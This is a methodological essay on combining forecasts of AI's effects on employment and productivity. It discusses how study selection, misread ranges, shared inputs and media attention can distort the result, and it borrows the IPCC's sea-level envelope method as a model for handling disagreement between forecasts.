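MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) lists 18 predictions of how many jobs automation would create or destroy, ranging from about a million to two billion. The table is weak evidence for the magazine's conclusion that nobody knows how many jobs will be lost, though the conclusion may be true. Some rows cover the whole world, others the United States, Britain or a sample of 15 countries. Their dates run from 2016 to 2035, and two have no date. The 18 predictions come from only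 12 forecasters, and four are from one research firm, Forrester.

Several of the US figures are the magazine's own calculations from percentages in the original studies. The OECD's entry, 13,594,320 jobs, is exactly 9% of 151,048,000. Arntz and colleagues had warned against treating jobs at risk as jobs lost. Frey and Osborne asked the magazine to remove their 47% because their study gave neither a number of lost jobs nor a timescale. The magazine removed it but kept the table entry based on the OECD's 9%, which also lacks both.

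TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) is a review of 28 studies of AI and job loss. According to the companion website, *AI & Jobs*, the group picked studies that news articles and opinion pieces cited most widely, then sorted them by what they found:

- 13 found that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement.
- 13 found it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs.
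- 2 found that new jobs will offset any displacement.

More than half of the studies in the top group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do.

TechEquity is an advocacy group that says its mission is to raise public awareness of economic harms from the tech industry and campaign for change. The MacArthur Foundation, which has given it an award, describes it as promoting regulation and leading a campaign on AI policy in California. This doesn't make the review wrong, but sorting the studies involved judgement, and so did the group's view that the more cautious studies were also more rigorous. At least one of its descriptions is inaccurate for the best-known exposure study. The website defines task exposure as whether AI could do a task as well as an expert, while Eloundou and colleagues asked whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

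Thirteen of 28 studies is 46%, but that doesn't mean a 46% chance of significant displacement, because the top group mixes findings about the present with forecasts, and a study that finds the effect unclear may have too little data to detect it. The sample is a reasonable guide to what newspaper readers have come across, which suits TechEquity's purpose, but it can't show what a typical study finds.

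### How selection decides the result

Suppose an analyst collects four estimates of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth: 0.07 percentage points from Acemoglu, 0.15 from Arnon, 0.425 from the midpoint of the OECD economists' 2024 range, and 0.9 from the midpoint of the range that second-hand summaries attribute to Aghion and Bunel. The average of all four is 0.39, but an analyst who used only two could get anything from 0.11 with the two lowest to 0.66 with the two highest.

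| Pair | Average, points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.07 and 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.07 and 0.425 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 and 0.425 | 0.29 |
| 0.07 and 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 and 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.425 and 0.9 | 0.66 |

The highest average is six times the lowest. An analyst could reasonably justify either one afterwards, because the two low figures come from researchers at US universities who model the US economy, and the two high ones come from economists in Europe. Averaging three figures instead of two still leaves a range of 0.22 to 0.49.

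The 0.425 is out of date and the 0.9 doesn't match the original paper, but better data don't solve the problem. Pairs drawn from the five corrected figures in the earlier conversion table have averages from 0.11 to 0.65, almost the same range.

### Errors with ranges

A range can't be checked against any single outcome if its two ends measure different things. For example, a headline might say that AI threatens "between 3% and 47% of jobs", a range that no study gave. The 3% is the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range for the share of workers who lose their jobs. The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk of automation, meaning jobs that machines might be able to do.

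MR Magazine's *Why No One Really Knows How Many Jobs Automation Will Replace*, a reprint of a Recode article, compared the OECD's estimate that 14% of jobs are at high risk with a higher estimate from another study. It described the gap as hundreds of millions of "potential lost jobs", although both studies had estimated risk rather than forecast losses.

Even careful writers also shorten ranges to one end. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, tried to separate hype from evidence but described Amodei as predicting 20% unemployment and the loss of half of all white-collar jobs. Amodei had warned of 10 to 20% unemployment and the loss of half of *entry-level* office jobs.

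Treating a range of scenarios as a confidence interval is a subtler mistake. Goldman's 3 to 14% range has no stated probability, and Goldman published nothing to help readers choose one. The choice matters. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a median of 6.5%, the chance that more than 10% of workers lose their jobs is about 14% when the range is read as a 95% interval, and about 35% when it is read as a 50% interval.

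The spread between sources understates the total uncertainty, because each forecaster could also be wrong. The five converted productivity forecasts have central estimates from 0.07 to 0.68 points. With the widths assumed earlier, the linear pool gives a 24% chance of a gain above 0.68 and a 12% chance of one below 0.07, so the true value has more than a one in three chance of falling outside the range of central estimates. In Karger and colleagues' survey, disagreement made up only about 16% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. The standard deviation from disagreement alone was therefore about 40% of the total (the square root of 0.16).

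### Shared inputs

Ten sources with highly correlated errors can provide little more information than one, as the formula for the effective number of forecasts shows. Nobody has enough data on past errors to measure that correlation for AI forecasts, but an analyst can read the methods sections and list the inputs that several forecasts share.

The most common shared input is the set of task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Lund and colleagues traced how later studies used these ratings. A Danish study of chatbots used them to decide which occupations to follow. A British study used them as one of four exposure measures, and a study of job postings in 39 countries used them as its main one. Another paper used them indirectly, by drawing on two studies that had built on them. If the 2023 ratings are wrong about an occupation, all of these studies may repeat the error. A 2026 study may also include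 a 2023 model's ratings of what AI can do, so its publication date can make its evidence seem newer than it is.

Those ratings are based on O\*NET, the US task database. Lund and colleagues point out that it has no separate category for data workers, who prepare the material AI systems learn from. Every index built on O\*NET has the same gap, so agreement among these indexes is not evidence about those workers.

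Anthropic's usage measure draws on real conversations, but it also depends on the 2023 ratings. As Mouchel and colleagues showed, it gives a positive score only to tasks rated feasible in 2023, so it is not an independent check on those ratings. This filter can create agreement where none exists. Suppose 110 of 200 tasks are rated feasible for AI and 90 are not, and people's use of Claude is unrelated to the ratings. If one task in ten passes the usage threshold in each group, 11 feasible tasks and 9 others pass. The formula sets those 9 to zero. The match then looks perfect because every task with a positive score was rated feasible.

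In practice the filter probably matters less than this, because only 3% of Claude use fell on tasks that the ratings called unexposed. The usage data also add information that the ratings lack. Anthropic found that US government projections of job growth to 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in its own measure, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. The two measures together deserve more weight than either would get alone, but less than two independent sources. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* similarly doesn't accept a hybrid score that mixes theoretical ratings with platform activity as independent evidence of adoption.

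Dashboards that gather scores from many organisations often miss these links. Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, combines risk scores for 62 occupations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Goldman Sachs, the World Economic Forum, Oxford and the OECD. It calls the research teams independent and treats a narrow range as a sign that they agree. But Anthropic's measure includes the ratings from OpenAI's study, and Arntz and colleagues' work for the OECD started from the Oxford scores. A narrow range could partly reflect that overlap.

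Sources can share methods as well as data. CityLab (2019) reported an estimate that around 25% of US jobs could face high exposure to automation. The estimate relied on the McKinsey Global Institute's method, so it could extend McKinsey's work but not independently confirm it.

### Media attention and interests

Even unbiased studies give a biased picture if only the most striking ones reach the public. Suppose true displacement is 6%, and ten studies estimate it independently with a standard error of 2 points. Their average will be close to 6%, but the largest estimate will typically be about 9%, so a reader who sees only that estimate would overestimate displacement by about half.

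Journals can have a similar effect if they prefer clear results to null ones. News coverage also adds weaker evidence. An essay from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes many news articles that relied on interviews and "quite speculative" analysis of broad labor market data to claim that AI was disrupting entry-level work. Its author thought the evidence on young workers was weak at best, partly because the main US household survey reaches few people of any given age and occupation.

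Searching the literature by a set rule helps keep analysts from choosing the studies they prefer, but it doesn't make the studies comparable. *Technology and jobs* systematically reviewed four decades of research and found that technology had created more jobs than it displaced. Live in the Future describes a 2026 review by Nassim Dehouche that covered 94 studies and followed PRISMA, a reporting standard from medicine. That review found a median fall of 23% in advertisements for junior and mid-level software jobs between 2022 and 2024. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns total employment over decades and the second concerns job advertisements in one field over two years.

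Many forecasters also have a financial interest in AI. Consultancies sell advice on adopting it, and banks finance AI companies and trade their securities. Data & Society (2026) quotes a newspaper report that backers of AI expect savings from replacing white-collar workers to more than repay the investment. Forecasts of extensive automation support that case.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess, though. An AI company might exaggerate displacement to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has warned of mass unemployment, while its economists have found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. Discounting every interested source by a fixed amount would therefore be arbitrary, and excluding them all would lose most of the data on how people use AI. It is more useful to record each source's interests and check whether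 the result changes when those with a stake are left out.

### Rules fixed in advance

The Stanford essay acknowledges its author's "added trust in evidence I produce myself". Most researchers probably feel the same, which is a good reason to write down the inclusion rules before looking at the results. For a displacement forecast, the rules might require a US figure for jobs lost published by the forecaster, a date, and access to the original study.

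These rules exclude all but two of the 18 rows in MIT Technology Review's table. Eight rows are about the United States, and seven of those have a date. The magazine extrapolated four of the seven figures, and one of the other three comes from ScienceAlert, a news site. The remaining two are Forrester's figure of 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and the Bank of England's figure of 80 million by 2035. An analyst would still need to check whether the Bank meant jobs lost or jobs at risk. The two dates are also eight years apart, so the figures shouldn't be averaged as they stand.

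A full source table should include the excluded forecasts, with a reason for each exclusion. For every forecast, it should give the answers to the nine checklist questions, the original wording, the inputs and their age, and the forecaster's interests. A reader who disagrees with an exclusion can then put the forecast back.

Each research group should normally contribute one estimate to the pool, its latest for the target quantity. Otherwise Forrester would be counted four times in the 2018 table, and Goldman Sachs once for every client note. If a group publishes several scenarios, the source table can list them all, with a single combined figure going into the pool.

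### Results under every defensible choice

Some choices have no clearly right answer even with good rules. A specification curve deals with this by computing the result for every defensible combination of choices and putting the results in order. For the five converted productivity forecasts, four choices are open to reasonable dispute:

- Use Acemoglu's 0.07 as published, or 0.14 after Arnon's suggested correction.
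- Spread Goldman's gain over 10, 15 or 20 years, which gives 0.94, 0.62 or 0.47.
- Count Acemoglu and Arnon as two sources, or average them into one because they share a formula and ratings.
- Take the arithmetic or the geometric average.

These make 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The results range from 0.28 to 0.57 points a year, with the middle half between 0.37 and 0.47. None is near the 0.11 or 0.65 that picking two sources could produce.

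The curve also shows which choices change the result most. On average, using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean adds 0.10 points. Counting the two low sources as one adds 0.08, and so does shortening Goldman's horizon from 20 years to 10. Correcting Acemoglu's figure adds only 0.03, so if time is limited, Goldman's horizon is worth checking before the dispute over Acemoglu's inputs.

The range from 0.28 to 0.57 shows how much the average depends on the analyst's choices. It isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't account for mistakes that all five forecasters share. The analyst also needs to set the list of choices in advance, because adding implausible options or dropping awkward ones would change the width of the range.

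Mouchel and colleagues similarly tested different weights on unbuilt software. The comparison of worker counts reversed as the weight changed, but at all five weights their index matched Claude use across occupations better than the 2023 benchmark did, so the finding about Claude use is safer to cite. In IZA World of Labor, Yin asks researchers to routinely publish the range of estimates across measurement approaches instead of one number.

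Leaving out one source at a time is a simpler test, but it can miss errors that come from inputs the sources share. Four of the five productivity forecasts use a version of Acemoglu's formula, so dropping one of those four leaves three others that use it. Dropping all four leaves a single forecast, so there is almost no way to tell from this set whether the formula is misleading.

### The IPCC's sea-level ranges

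Climate scientists have faced the same problem with sea level forecasts. Different methods give different rates of ice sheet melt, and no one can yet check the forecasts for 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has published several solutions. In its comparison of earlier projections, the IPCC adjusts them to a common period, groups them by emissions scenario and labels them by how they treat the ice sheets.

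For its sixth assessment, the IPCC used an envelope. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, explain how it works. Each method gives a full probability distribution under a stated emissions scenario. At any quantile p, the envelope runs from the lowest of the methods' values to the highest:

lower edge at p = smallest of W₁(p), W₂(p), …

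upper edge at p = largest of W₁(p), W₂(p), …

Here W₁(p) is method 1's p quantile, and so on. The published range goes from the lower edge at 17% to the upper edge at 83%. It contains every method's own 17% to 83% range, so under every method it has at least a 66% chance of containing the outcome. The IPCC calls such a range "likely".

This is legitimate here because all the methods forecast the same quantity for the same date and scenario, and the two ends have stated probabilities. It may look like joining one study's low end to another's high end, which went wrong with the 3% and the 47% because those conditions weren't met.

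The IPCC also had to decide which of its four methods could set the likely range. It used only the two in which it had medium confidence. These relied on groups of ice-sheet models and covered processes that scientists understand fairly well. It had low confidence in the other two, a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and a structured survey of experts' judgement. The IPCC chart shows the wider range from all four methods in lighter shading, and only for a low and a very high emissions scenario.

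Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024) report in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* that, under very high emissions, the chance of seas rising by more than a metre by 2100 is between 2% and 51%, depending on the method. An average would hide that the right figure for a planner depends almost entirely on which account of the ice sheets is correct.

The same calculation works for the productivity forecasts, using the 80% ranges assumed earlier.

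| Range | Points a year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.07 to 0.68 | Disagreement between best guesses |
| Linear pool, 80% range | 0.06 to 0.99 | One distribution with equal weights |
| Envelope of 80% ranges | 0.035 to 1.36 | Every source gives this at least 80% |

The envelope needs no weights, so nobody has to decide how much to trust Acemoglu compared with Goldman. But adding a source can only widen it or leave it unchanged, so one careless forecast can make it too wide to be useful. It also doesn't give a single probability. The sources' probabilities for a gain above 0.5 points range from almost zero to 72%, and a budget office that needs one number would still have to pool them.

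### What strict rules leave out

Strict rules may exclude useful forecasts, and the IPCC's history supports this objection. Kopp and colleagues note that the IPCC's first three assessments left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their projection tables because the assessment authors thought a large contribution to sea-level rise was unlikely. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) reports that most of the other projections it compared exceeded the IPCC's upper estimates. It suggests that reports with many authors may lean towards cautious conclusions, and that the caveats tend to disappear when others repeat the headline numbers.

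Selection rules could exclude important AI forecasts in the same way. Requiring a date would exclude Goldman's forecast of a 15% productivity gain, requiring peer review would exclude most evidence from the past year, and requiring a long track record would exclude every forecaster. The forecasts most likely to fail such rules are those about AI speeding up its own development, which have little data behind them but would matter most if they were right.

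A report can sort forecasts into two tiers. Forecasts that meet the selection rules produce the main figure, and the others produce a wider range, reported with lower confidence. For AI productivity, the main tier might contain estimates that start from measured time savings and adoption, while the wider tier could include forecasts in which AI accelerates research.

The IPCC gave no 5% to 95% range for sea level. Grandey and colleagues provide one because they think some users need it, such as someone siting a power station, who needs to know about the unlikely extremes. Their method averages the two medium-confidence distributions between the 17% and 83% quantiles. Outside those limits, it gradually shifts weight to the outer edges of the four-method envelope. At the 95% quantile, the medium-confidence average has 0.05/0.17, or 29%, of the weight and the outer edge has 71%. Under high emissions,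 this gives a 5% to 95% range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100.

Grandey and colleagues accept that the weights are a judgement. The weights rest on the assumption that the better-understood methods are reliable in the centre of the distribution but too narrow at the edges. That is plausible for ice sheets but less clearly true of AI, where a surprise in the technology could move the most likely outcome as well as the extremes. If so, the less certain forecasts should affect the centre too.

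Even the wider tier needs a test for entry. MIT Technology Review's table includes a prediction by the futurist Thomas Frey of two billion jobs lost by 2030, more than twice McKinsey's highest figure. In an envelope, that one prediction would set the upper end. The IPCC was selective even in its low-confidence tier, which held a published model of a specific physical process and a formal survey of specialists. A similar standard for AI forecasts could reasonably require an explanation of how the outcome would come about and what evidence would count against it.
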